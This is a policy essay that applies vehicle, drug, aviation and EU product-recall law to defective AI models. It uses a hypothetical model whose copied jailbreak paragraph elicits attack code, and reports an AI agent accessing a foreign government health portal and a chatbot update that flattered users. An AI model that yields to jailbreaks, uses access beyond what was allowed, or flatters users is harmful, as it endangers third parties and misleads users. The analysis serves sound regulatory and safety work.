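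A defect is much harder to prove when the failure leaves no broken part behind. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the government claimed that the brakes on some GM cars locked too early and made them skid. The evidence was circumstantial, since a car with perfect brakes can also skid. The court called this a "starkly different situation" from the broken wheels, and the government lost. Evidence of a defect in an AI model can be of either kind. If a model gives instructions it should have refused to give, the transcript shows the failure as plainly as a broken wheel does. If someone claims that a chatbot's advice made an illness worse, the case is more like the skidding cars, because the patient might have got worse anyway.

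### From complaint to order

Very few of these disputes reach court. NHTSA handles most potential defects through an internal process, described in its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). The process begins with complaints, which anyone can file, and the agency receives more than 6,000 a month. Manufacturers also submit quarterly figures on warranty claims, customer complaints and dealer reports, along with details of deaths and injuries blamed on a defect.

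Staff discard the complaints that have nothing to do with vehicle safety and score the remaining problems on a grid that combines how often a failure happens, adjusted for the number of vehicles, with how severe it is. Severity depends partly on whether the driver would get a warning. In the agency's generic version, a failure that can kill without warning scores yellow at the lowest of five frequency levels and red at all the others. If the driver would probably get a warning, the same failure is green at the lowest two levels and doesn't turn red until the fourth. A grid for AI models could use the same distinction, because most people will notice when a chatbot's answer is gibberish but few will notice a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph.

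If the score is high enough, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the maker in writing for complaints, claims and technical documents. If that doesn't settle the question, it begins an engineering analysis, in which it can test parts in a laboratory and ask rival makers how often theirs fail. If the evidence points to a safety defect and the maker still hasn't acted, the agency may convene a panel of its experts and then request a recall in writing.

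The agency then makes a formal initial decision that a defect exists and publishes it with the evidence. The maker and anyone else with an interest can argue against it. After that, the agency can make a final decision and order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy. If the maker refuses, the Department of Justice can sue, and the government has to prove the defect from the beginning.

Makers usually agree to a recall long before NHTSA orders one. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed a closer look, and oversaw 966 recalls covering 38.6 million vehicles. It counted only 88 formal investigations, and it says that makers often chose to recall after informal discussions. Its power to order a recall probably matters mainly as a threat.

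The process is also slow. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that 33 of 35 sampled investigations had missed their targets. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in 365. In the investigations from 2018 and 2019, these stages averaged 617 and 1,001 days. Preliminary evaluations in the 2021 group averaged 296 days, but half of its eight cases were still open at the time of the count, so that average was bound to rise.

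Extra staff did not obviously help the defects office, which grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021 and still opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year. Staff blamed the volume of correspondence and manufacturers' requests for more time. The auditors also found that 41% of the records of potential defects had no priority score. Any member of the public can petition for an investigation and should get a decision within 120 days. One petitioner waited 331 days for an approval and another waited 695 days for a denial, partly because officials wanted time to word their refusals tactfully.

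Many developers would replace an AI model before a twenty-month preliminary evaluation of it had finished. A regulator that copied this process for AI would need some power to act before it reached a decision. Vehicle law includes a modest power of this kind, which since 1974 has let the government require a manufacturer to send owners a provisional warning while the two sides argue in court.

### Harm as the price of a benefit

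Drug regulators ask a different question, because almost every useful drug harms somebody. Chemotherapy can make patients very ill, and doctors give it to them anyway because the cancer is worse. So the regulator asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the people who are meant to take the drug. (A contaminated batch is defective whatever the benefits, much like a car that breaches a standard.)

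Vioxx is an example of weighing a product's risks against its benefits. The results of the trial that ended its sales imply about one extra heart attack, stroke or similar event for every 139 people who took the drug for a year. But the drug was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller. For most people with sore joints who could take other drugs, the risk outweighed that benefit. The decision might be closer for a patient with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers.

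Whether a product is defective can therefore depend on how it is used. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The judges in the truck case similarly thought that a part that fails in police cars, which officers drive hard, might not be defective in a family car.

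Weighing a product's benefits against its risks requires figures for both. Drug regulators have them because a company must measure the benefit in trials before it can sell the drug. No developer has to do the same for a general-purpose AI model.

### A defect in a model with no specification

A wheel has a rated load and a drug has an approved use, but a general-purpose model has neither, and its developer hopes people will find uses for it that nobody has thought of. A defective model could be defined in at least three ways, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

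Suppose a developer offers Model M through a website and an API, and promises in a published safety document that M will refuse to write code for breaking into other people's computers. Then a student discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. When she pastes a certain paragraph in front of her request, M writes code that successfully attacks test systems in 30 out of 100 tries. Without it, M refuses every time. Meanwhile, thousands of security staff use M to find holes in their own software before criminals do.

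On the first definition, a model is defective when it departs from the safeguards its developer has stated, and M clearly does. This test is attractive because an outsider can run it in an afternoon, before anyone is harmed. It resembles checking a vehicle against a safety standard, except that here the developer has written the standard. If M's developer had promised only "reasonable steps to discourage misuse", the same behaviour would arguably have kept the promise. Researchers who graded twelve developers' frameworks in 2025 found many commitments too vague to check, and the risk of a recall for every broken promise would give developers good reason to make vaguer ones. A regulator could avoid this problem by writing a minimum list of safeguards itself.

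This definition also needs a rule about abuse, since no safeguard holds against every possible prompt. By the reasoning in the truck case, a developer should expect people to use a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum, just as a truck maker should expect people to overload a pickup. But a jailbreak that took a team of specialists three weeks might count as gross abuse and excuse the developer. That exception suits trucks better than AI models. Most people who overload a truck are careless, and the law can reasonably ignore the few who do something absurd, but the people willing to spend three weeks on a jailbreak are the ones the safeguard is supposed to stop.

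The second definition comes from drug law, and on it M is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Say that security staff use M to fix 50,000 holes a month and that criminals would otherwise have used 1% of them. Then M prevents 500 break-ins a month. If the jailbreak leads to 40 extra break-ins, M is well worth having. But if criminals would have used only 0.05% of the holes, M prevents just 25 break-ins and does more harm than good. The answer flips when that share falls below 0.08%, and nobody knows what the share is. (The figures also treat all break-ins as equally bad, which they aren't.)

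This test works better when it compares M as it stands with a repaired M. A drug company can't remove a side effect and keep the medicine, but a developer can often repair a model. If a filter would stop the jailbreak and block only a few legitimate requests, then leaving M unrepaired carries a risk with almost no benefit, and M could count as defective even if its total benefits are enormous. This comparison also needs much less data, because the regulator only has to estimate what the filter would change.

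The third definition is based on marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond that of other available products. Suppose that a rival model, which anyone can download, writes working attack code in 28 of the same 100 tests without any jailbreak. M then adds very little risk, so it isn't defective on this definition. If the rival succeeded in only 5 tests, M would add a lot. Whether M is defective therefore depends on what other companies have released, and M could become acceptable because a less careful developer published something worse. If two developers release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own adds little risk because the other's is available.

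Vehicle law has some room for comparison. The judges in the truck case told courts to consider how often comparable parts fail, and NHTSA asks rival makers for their failure rates. But this is only one of several considerations, and if the rival's parts are just as bad, the agency can investigate the rival as well. Marginal risk seems more useful later, when choosing a remedy, because withdrawing M achieves little if an equally capable model can be downloaded for free. Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 over whether a jailbreak justified removing Claude Fable 5, and who was right depends largely on which of these tests one prefers.

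The two vehicle triggers suggest a way to combine the first two definitions. A regulator could treat the breach of a stated or required safeguard as enough on its own, and weigh risk against benefit only for hazards that no safeguard covers.

### A model bill on defective AI

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a draft law for US states to adopt. It would classify a frontier model as a "product" and its developer as the manufacturer, so injured people could sue under ordinary product liability law.

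The bill contains no single definition of a defective model. A court would begin with the three kinds of defect that US law already recognises: a manufacturing defect, a design defect and a failure to warn. It would then consider three further groups of factors:

- Could a person understand, direct and overrule the model in time to prevent the harm? A stop button that nobody could realistically use in the circumstances doesn't settle the matter in the developer's favour.
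- Did the developer and the other companies involved keep up reasonable safety and security measures? These include securing the weights, monitoring the model after release, and having safeguards "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks.
- Did the developer test the model well enough before release, using people with enough independence, time and access to find its faults?

A developer that followed common industry practice could still lose. For Model M, the copied paragraph would count heavily against the developer, and the three-week specialist attack would probably count much less. This test is close to the first definition above, but it uses what is "reasonable" in place of the developer's own promise. The listed factors don't include whether other models are just as dangerous. They also leave out the model's benefits, although courts in many states already weigh a product's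 usefulness when they judge its design.

Parts of the bill resemble the truck case. A developer could escape liability by showing that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm, but the developer would have to prove this, as GM had to prove gross abuse. The exception would not cover a modification that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. A company that publishes a model's weights would therefore have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen users removing the safeguards.

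Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If they couldn't produce these records, the court could assume that the contents were unfavourable to them. Keeping logs for that long would conflict strongly with the privacy reasons for deleting them quickly.

The bill has a weakness as a test for recalls because most of its factors concern how carefully the developer behaved. That makes sense when a court is deciding who should pay for an injury, but the judges in the truck case looked at how the wheels performed. A maker has to recall a dangerous wheel even if it was careful in making it. The bill also applies only after someone has been hurt, and it gives no agency the power to investigate or order a recall.

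### Who must report what, and by when

Once a company knows that something has gone wrong, it usually has to tell an authority. The deadlines vary from a day to more than two weeks:

| Product or rule | What the company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | A suspected side effect that is serious and not on the label | FDA | 15 calendar days after the company first receives the information |
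| Vehicles (US) | A safety defect, or a breach of a safety standard | NHTSA | 5 working days after the maker or NHTSA determines that it exists |
| Aircraft (US) | A failure, malfunction or defect that has led to a listed event, such as certain fires | Federal Aviation Administration | 24 hours after the maker determines that it has happened, with extra time at weekends and holidays |
| Consumer products (EU) | A product that the maker has reason to believe is dangerous | National market surveillance authorities, through an online portal | Immediately |
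| Consumer products (EU) | A death or serious injury that the product has caused | Authorities in the country where it happened | Without undue delay once the maker knows |
| General-purpose AI (EU Code of Practice) | A serious incident involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, all from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement |
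| Frontier AI (California, SB 53) | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Frontier AI (New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The table includes two kinds of duty. Drug companies and AI developers must report events, while car makers must report a conclusion about their product. A drug company must report a serious, unexpected reaction even if it is convinced that something else made the patient ill. A car maker's five days to report begin only once someone has concluded that there is a safety defect.

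None of the three AI rules requires a developer to report a jailbreak merely because it works. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, mostly requires an injury, a death or a catastrophic risk. If the student told M's developer about her paragraph and nobody had yet used it to cause harm, the developer would probably not have to report it. A car maker that found an equally serious fault in a brake pipe would have to report it even if it had not yet caused a crash.

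### When the clock starts

The starting point of a deadline often matters more than its length, and for vehicles the official texts differ on what it is. The U.S. Code requires a maker to give notice once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect concerns safety, within a reasonable time after it "first decides" this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) starts a deadline of five working days when a defect "has been determined to be safety related". NHTSA's public guide counts from when the maker "knew or should have known", which is much stricter, but the guide does not have the force of law.

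If the reporting deadline runs only from when the maker decides that a product is defective, the maker can delay reporting by delaying the decision. For example, engineers might confirm a steering fault in January and send a memo to a committee. The committee meets in April and asks for another study. In July it postpones the decision because two members are on holiday. In October it finally decides that the fault is a safety defect, and the company reports it four working days later. The company has not lied and can claim to have met its deadline, but its customers have driven with bad steering for nine months.

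GM's ignition switch is a well-known case of late reporting. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, could cause a crash by cutting the engine while the car was moving, and it could also disable the airbags. In 2014, when GM agreed to pay a penalty for reporting the defect late, PBS linked it to 2.6 million cars, 31 crashes and 13 deaths. The same news report gives two dates for when GM knew about the problem, one more than ten years earlier and the other November 2009. The difference may be because a large company can know about a problem for years before anyone there calls it a defect. Even the later date was more than four years before the recall.

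NHTSA had reviewed these cars before, but according to Automotive Fleet, the agency said GM hadn't told it about the defect at the time. The agency had complaints and crash reports but lacked GM's engineering knowledge, which would have explained them.

GM signed a consent order, a settlement that binds a company without a trial. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that GM had admitted missing the five-day deadline. The order (NHTSA, 2014) set the penalty at $35 million, the most the law then allowed, or about $13.50 for each of the 2.6 million cars. The Transportation Secretary, Anthony Foxx, asked Congress to raise the limit to $300 million, which would still have been only about $115 a car. GM also promised to speed up its process for deciding whether to recall vehicles, which had been so slow that it made the deadline meaningless.

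Vehicle regulations contain several safeguards against this kind of delay, and an AI law could borrow them. A maker's defect report must include a chronology of the main events behind its decision, with the dates on which it received warranty claims and field reports, so officials can see how long it took to act on them. The first report only has to identify the maker, the vehicles and the defect. The maker can send the rest once it has confirmed the facts, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as an excuse to wait. Makers must also send the agency quarterly figures on claims and complaints, whether or not they have decided anything. Federal law protects employees who report defects to the agency. A stricter AI law could copy the drug rule and start the reporting period when the developer receives a credible report.

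An incident at OpenAI shows what such a rule would have to deal with. In June 2026 one of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software, accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September, at least two months later, which is far longer than any deadline in the table. Whether the company was slow also depends on when its staff noticed the access and when they understood what it meant. The deadline would differ depending on whether the clock started with the access, its discovery or a formal decision, and the company is best placed to know the last two dates.

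The AI rules in the table might not have required a report to Australia. They require reports to authorities in the EU, California and New York, and the agency whose portal an AI agent has entered may be elsewhere. A car maker has to notify its customers as well as the regulator, but the people an AI agent harms may never have been customers of its developer.

The American vehicle rules also apply only to vehicles that have left the maker's direct control. That limit makes sense for cars, because a car still in the factory can't injure people on the road. But an AI agent running on its developer's own computers can reach a government website in another country, so a reporting duty that began only when a model went on sale would miss some of the most important incidents.

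## Choosing a remedy: airworthiness directives and graded corrections

After a defect is reported, someone must decide what to do about the products already in use, how soon to do it, and whether people may keep using them in the meantime. Aviation authorities make these decisions through airworthiness directives, which are a useful precedent for AI because two of the best-known recent cases involved faulty software.

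### How a directive works

Under the rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can issue a directive only after making two findings. One is that a product has an unsafe condition. The other is that the same condition probably affects, or will come to affect, others built to its type design, meaning the approved design that all aircraft of a model share. The FAA can issue a directive if a bolt works loose because the design makes it too short, since every aircraft of that type probably has the same problem, but not if a mechanic forgot to tighten the bolt on one aircraft.

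Neither finding requires a minimum number of failures. The government collected reports of 436 broken wheels for its case against General Motors, but the FAA can act on a single incident if engineers can show from the design that it is likely to happen again.

In each directive, the FAA names the models covered, the action operators must take, and the deadline, called the compliance time. The action may be an inspection, a limit on how pilots fly the aircraft, or a repair. For the most serious hazards, operators must act before the aircraft's next flight.

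A directive binds whoever operates the aircraft. An airline that flies an aircraft without doing the required work breaks the law again on every flight. In a car recall, the maker must offer a repair, but the owner can ignore the notice and keep driving. Aviation can be stricter partly because there are few operators and the FAA knows who most of them are.

A directive still applies after an operator alters the aircraft, even if the alteration changed the part the directive concerns. However, anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, such as a different repair or a later deadline, if it provides an acceptable level of safety, and may use it once the responsible FAA manager approves it.

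An AI law that copied this system would have to decide who the operator is. For a hosted model it would be the developer or the cloud platform, but for a model on a customer's private network it would be the customer, and an order addressed only to the developer would not bind that customer. The rule on altered aircraft would also be useful, because customers often train a model further for their own purposes and could otherwise claim that the result was a different model.

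The finding about other products of the same type would be easy to make for AI, since all copies of a model's weights are identical. But a directive on one company's model would not cover a rival's model with the same weakness, even though a jailbreak that works on one model sometimes works on several. Aviation authorities have only partly solved this problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) invites people to report similar faults in products that a directive doesn't cover.

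The FAA ordinarily issues a directive by publishing a proposal, collecting comments and then making a final rule. If waiting would be dangerous, it can find "good cause" to publish a rule without collecting comments first. That rule takes effect at once or within days, and the FAA invites comments afterwards. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to the owners and operators it knows of without waiting for publication, and they must comply from the day they receive it.

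### The A320: back to earlier software

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the problem after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' notice reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

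Airbus suspected a computer that controls the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down. EASA later explained that a software update had introduced a weakness in the computer, and Airbus believed that solar flares could corrupt its data. In the worst case, the elevators could move hard enough to overstress the airframe.

On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to correct the fault, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to replace the computer's latest version, L104, with the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. The only exception was that they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where they could do the work. They could not reinstall L104 afterwards or change an unaffected A320 into an affected configuration.

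The regulators let Airbus design the remedy. EASA required airlines to follow Airbus's instructions, and the FAA required them to comply with EASA's directive. This allowed both agencies to act within hours, but they depended on Airbus having understood the fault correctly.

About 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft were potentially affected. CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*, a Reuters story, reported that the software change would take about two hours per aircraft, and industry sources expected it to be enough for about two thirds of the jets. More than 1,000 others might have needed new hardware, though later estimates were lower. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification (Airbus, 2025).

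The labour was cheap. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of these models might need the change, at $255 of labour each, or $140,250 in total. The agency had no reliable figure for parts. The disruption cost much more. Avianca, a Colombian airline, said the recall affected over 70% of its fleet, and it stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December.

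The regulators acted on thin evidence. When Airbus made its decision, the link between the software and the JetBlue incident was "possible but unproven", according to Aaj TV's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), and the US investigation was still open in January 2026. But the worst possible outcome was the loss of an aircraft, and an older version of the software could be reinstalled within hours. The decision would have been much harder if the only remedy had been a year-long redesign.

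EASA later replaced the emergency order through its ordinary process. It published its *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) on 16 April, took comments until 30 April and issued the final version on 8 July. Under EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), airlines can also comply by fitting a later computer that Airbus has approved for the aircraft, as long as it isn't the faulty version. For more than seven months before that, the standard remedy had been the older software.

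### The 737 MAX: a remedy that failed

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. Investigators found that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the sensor's readings showed the nose too high. Each time the pilots used a switch on the controls to bring the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after they released the switch.

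The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It required pilots to follow a revised procedure under certain conditions but did not change the software. According to FAA (2020), this was an interim measure, and the agency immediately afterwards told Boeing to work on the software. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people.

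On 13 March the FAA grounded the aircraft with an emergency order of prohibition. It can issue such an order when it finds a safety emergency that requires immediate action, but it must then start a proceeding about the emergency at once. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2020), the notice that ended the grounding, lists what had to replace the order: approval of Boeing's changed design, and a new directive requiring the same changes in aircraft already built. The FAA proposed that directive in August 2020 and issued it on 18 November, 20 months after the grounding.

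Airlines had to meet several conditions before each aircraft could carry passengers again, most of them set out in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020):

- They had to install new flight control software. It compares two sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.
- They had to install new display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree. Before the change, this warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional indicator.
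- They had to change some of the wiring to the tail, test both sensors and complete a readiness flight.
- They had to adopt new flight manual procedures, train their pilots and carry out any maintenance that was due.

More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it. A separate board of experts who had not worked on the original certification also reviewed Boeing's fix. Even so, EASA (2020) proposed its own directive instead of adopting the FAA's.

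In 2018 the FAA relied on the crew to recognise the fault and respond correctly, but in 2020 it required new software that did not make safe flight depend on how quickly the crew reacted to any foreseeable failure of the system. A warning to doctors that a chatbot sometimes gives wrong drug doses resembles the 2018 directive, since it works only if a busy person notices the error in time. Such a warning might be adequate for a few days while the developer prepares a better remedy.

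Grounding the MAX also gave the FAA time to work out the remedy. The FAA could order the A320 work immediately because it knew what was needed, but it had to stop MAX flights before it could decide the conditions for restarting them. An AI regulator would need both powers, and a duty like the FAA's to start a proceeding immediately, so that an emergency shutdown doesn't continue just because nobody has decided how it should end.

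### Corrections for a hosted model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy applied similar ideas to AI in *Deployment corrections*. They borrowed from cybersecurity incident response and listed actions a developer could take after release, from blocking one user to destroying the model. They wanted developers to have intermediate options because a company that can only leave a model running or shut it off will probably leave it running for too long. Legislators have since included graded orders in the AI Kill Switch Act.

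Their list applies only where the developer or another company upstream controls access to the model. The options below are ordered roughly from mild to drastic, though the order can change with the case. The test case for them is Model M, the hypothetical model that writes attack code when someone pastes in the jailbreak paragraph.

**Retraining a safeguard.** M's developer could train it to refuse requests that contain the paragraph, or train a separate classifier to block them. Legitimate users would lose very little, and the developer could deploy the change to everyone at once. After discovering the extortion campaign described in its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and built a new classifier to look for similar activity.

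The change takes time to train and test, and it blocks some harmless requests by mistake. For example, a security engineer testing her own company's network may ask for much the same code as an attacker. The change fails when a reworded prompt gets past the new safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual training methods steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability, so another jailbreak may draw it out again.

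A developer can disable or limit a model's capabilities by turning off web browsing, stopping customers from training the model further, shortening the text it can handle at once, or preventing it from running programs by itself. In July 2023 OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's browsing feature after finding that it could show users the full text of paywalled pages, and restored it in September.

Disabling a feature is quick and easy to check, because the feature is either on or off. But everybody loses it, including customers who have built products around it. It also works only when the hazard depends on a feature that the developer can detach. If M's developer stopped it from running code, the criminal would copy the code and run it on his own machine. If the developer stopped M from writing code at all, most of its customers would have little reason to keep it.

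**Restricting users.** A developer can ban known abusers (a blocklist) or limit access to approved people (an allowlist). Blocklists don't affect ordinary users, and developers already use them routinely. An allowlist is better suited to a hazard like M's, because security staff could keep using the model while the developer shuts out everyone it hasn't checked. Those checks cost money and reduce privacy, and they tend to exclude people without an employer to vouch for them, probably including the student who found the jailbreak.

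Banned users can open new accounts or steal someone else's. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a company decides against keeping a dangerous model open to approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. People who reach a model through another firm's product are also harder to identify.

The developer can **throttle** a model by limiting how many requests each user sends, how long a conversation lasts or how many applications use the model. It can impose or lift these limits within minutes. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after long conversations had produced bizarre and hostile replies. Throttling is most useful against harms that depend on high volume, such as spam or thousands of automated agents working at once. It affects the heaviest users most, and many of them are legitimate businesses.

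A rate limit would achieve almost nothing against M. If each try independently has a 30% chance of success, someone limited to ten requests an hour still has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% chance of getting working attack code within the hour. A limit strict enough to stop that person would make the model useless to everyone else.

**Reverting to an earlier version.** This was the remedy for the A320, and it is much easier for a hosted model because nobody has to install software by hand in 6,000 cockpits. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began reverting to the previous version on 28 April and finished in about a day. Users kept a working service, and the company didn't need to understand the fault completely before acting.

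A developer that reverts loses every improvement in the newer version, which may include other safety fixes, and it has to keep the old version ready to run. Reverting doesn't help if the older version has the same hazard. An update introduced the A320's weakness, but the MAX had MCAS from the start, so it had no safe earlier version to go back to. Many jailbreaks also work on older models, so M's developer would need to test the paragraph on the previous version before reverting. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest also withdrawing older versions when their safety is unclear.

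In a **full shutdown**, a developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the computers that run it, or delete it. The developer can also promise not to bring the model back until an independent reviewer agrees, which is close to what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. A developer can shut a model down without diagnosing the fault, and users can't find a new jailbreak afterward, at least on the developer's own service. A shutdown can also be temporary, as with Claude Fable 5, which came back in July 2026 after a fix.

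Shutting down a model is also the most disruptive option. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. A careful company could also lose customers to a careless one. Models become harder to remove the longer they are in use. The paper's two historical examples were easier because they happened before many people had come to depend on the models. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

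A developer can combine these options. In an example from the paper, evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen triggers an emergency meeting. The company then keeps the model open to customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. To do this, the company must already know which customers have safety-critical uses, and its contracts must allow the change. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing with those customers beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

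They also want developers to settle in advance who can order a correction. Some corrections should be automatic, because reviewing a pathogen design after the user has received it is too late. For the rest, they mention the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. A junior analyst with that power could stop a dangerous model on a Saturday night, but could also cut off service to thousands of businesses by mistake, so the power probably makes more sense for throttling a model than for shutting it down completely.

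### What removal costs

Drug regulators have had to reverse withdrawals that protected some patients but left others without a good treatment. In November 2000 Glaxo Wellcome withdrew Lotronex, a medicine for irritable bowel syndrome in women, after some patients developed dangerous bowel complications and several died. Patients with severe symptoms had few alternatives and campaigned to get it back. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it to return for women with the most severe form of the illness, under a special prescribing programme.

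The makers of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because a few patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. In one large trial the drug had cut relapses from about 0.81 to 0.26 per patient per year, or roughly 550 fewer relapses a year among 1,000 patients. Researchers later put the risk of the infection at about one patient in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. Patients differ in whether they would accept that risk. The FDA allowed sales to resume in June 2006, with a registry to track everyone who took the drug.

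In both cases the remedy was an allowlist, but patients went more than a year without the drug before the allowlist was in place. The companies could not have offered the programme immediately, because they needed time to learn who was at risk and to build it. But a limited exception for the sickest patients, with close monitoring, might have helped some of them in the meantime.

The clearest AI example of harm from removing a model came from a product launch, not a safety decision. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained that the change had broken their work routines, and others said they had lost a companion they talked to every day. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within a week. Developers kept their API access throughout.

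The protest showed that people can depend on a particular model even when a newer one replaces it immediately, but not how many people do, since users who post complaints are not a random sample. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

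GPT-4o also complicates the comparison with medicine. A patient with severe bowel disease wants Lotronex because she is ill, and that reason is separate from the drug's danger. With a chatbot that flatters people, the quality that attaches some users to it may also harm them. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to relatives' suicides, which the company disputes. If users protest at losing such a model, a regulator can't simply treat the protest as evidence of its benefits. It can't ignore the protest either, because losing a companion overnight could be dangerous for someone who is already unwell. Notice, a gradual transition and information about where to get help would reduce that risk, unless the hazard is too urgent to allow them.

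Model M illustrates how much the choice of remedy depends on what would be lost by removing the model. In the earlier example, its jailbreak causes 40 extra break-ins a month, while its legitimate users prevent either 500 or 25. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter stops 90% of the extra break-ins and blocks 2% of legitimate work, while an allowlist stops 95% and shuts out 20% of legitimate work. The table shows the net number of break-ins each remedy prevents per month.

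| Remedy | If M prevents 500 break-ins | If M prevents 25 break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 36 − 10 = 26 | 36 − 0.5 = 35.5 |
| Allowlist | 38 − 100 = −62 | 38 − 5 = 33 |
| Shutdown | 40 − 500 = −460 | 40 − 25 = 15 |

The filter is best in both columns, so the developer can choose it without knowing how useful M is. Shutdown helps only if M does little good, and even then the 15 is generous, because it doesn't account for criminals switching to another model.

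The result changes if criminals learn to get around the filter. If the filter stops only 10% of the extra break-ins, it prevents 3.5 a month in the second column, and both the allowlist and the shutdown do better. If the harm is a pandemic instead of a break-in, a small chance that the filter will fail may justify a shutdown, whichever column is right.

A developer choosing a remedy rarely knows how well a new filter will hold. One way to find out is to test the filter during a brief shutdown of the model. If M prevents 500 break-ins a month, a two-day shutdown allows about 33 that M would have prevented and stops about three that the jailbreak would have caused, so even a short pause increases break-ins overall. For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, two days without the model would be a small loss by comparison, provided that hospitals and emergency services had a fallback ready.

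## Who can order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled

The developer of Model M, the hypothetical model that writes attack code after a jailbreak, might reject every possible remedy. A filter costs money, an allowlist drives customers away, and the company may believe that its critics exaggerate the danger. Someone outside the company then needs the legal power to act. The European Union has given its authorities that power, and the US Congress is still debating it.

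### The chain of duties in EU product safety law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer goods and fills gaps left by more specific safety laws. Businesses may sell only safe products, and everyone in the supply chain has duties. These businesses are called "economic operators" in the consolidated text (European Union, 2026), and they include manufacturers, importers, distributors and warehouse companies that store and ship goods for others.

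Suppose a factory outside the EU makes the kettle with the loose handle. The manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale, keep the technical documents for ten years, record complaints, and mark the kettle with its name and address and a type, batch or serial number. The importer must check that the manufacturer has done this and add its own name and address. The shop must check the labels and refuse to sell a kettle it has reason to think is dangerous. At least one business inside the EU must take responsibility for the product, so an authority always has someone within its jurisdiction.

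Each business must also be able to name its supplier and the businesses it supplied. An inspector who finds one bad kettle in a Lisbon shop can therefore trace it back to the importer, then to every other shop that received the same batch. The inspector usually can't trace the kettles to the people who bought them, because shops don't record those sales by customer.

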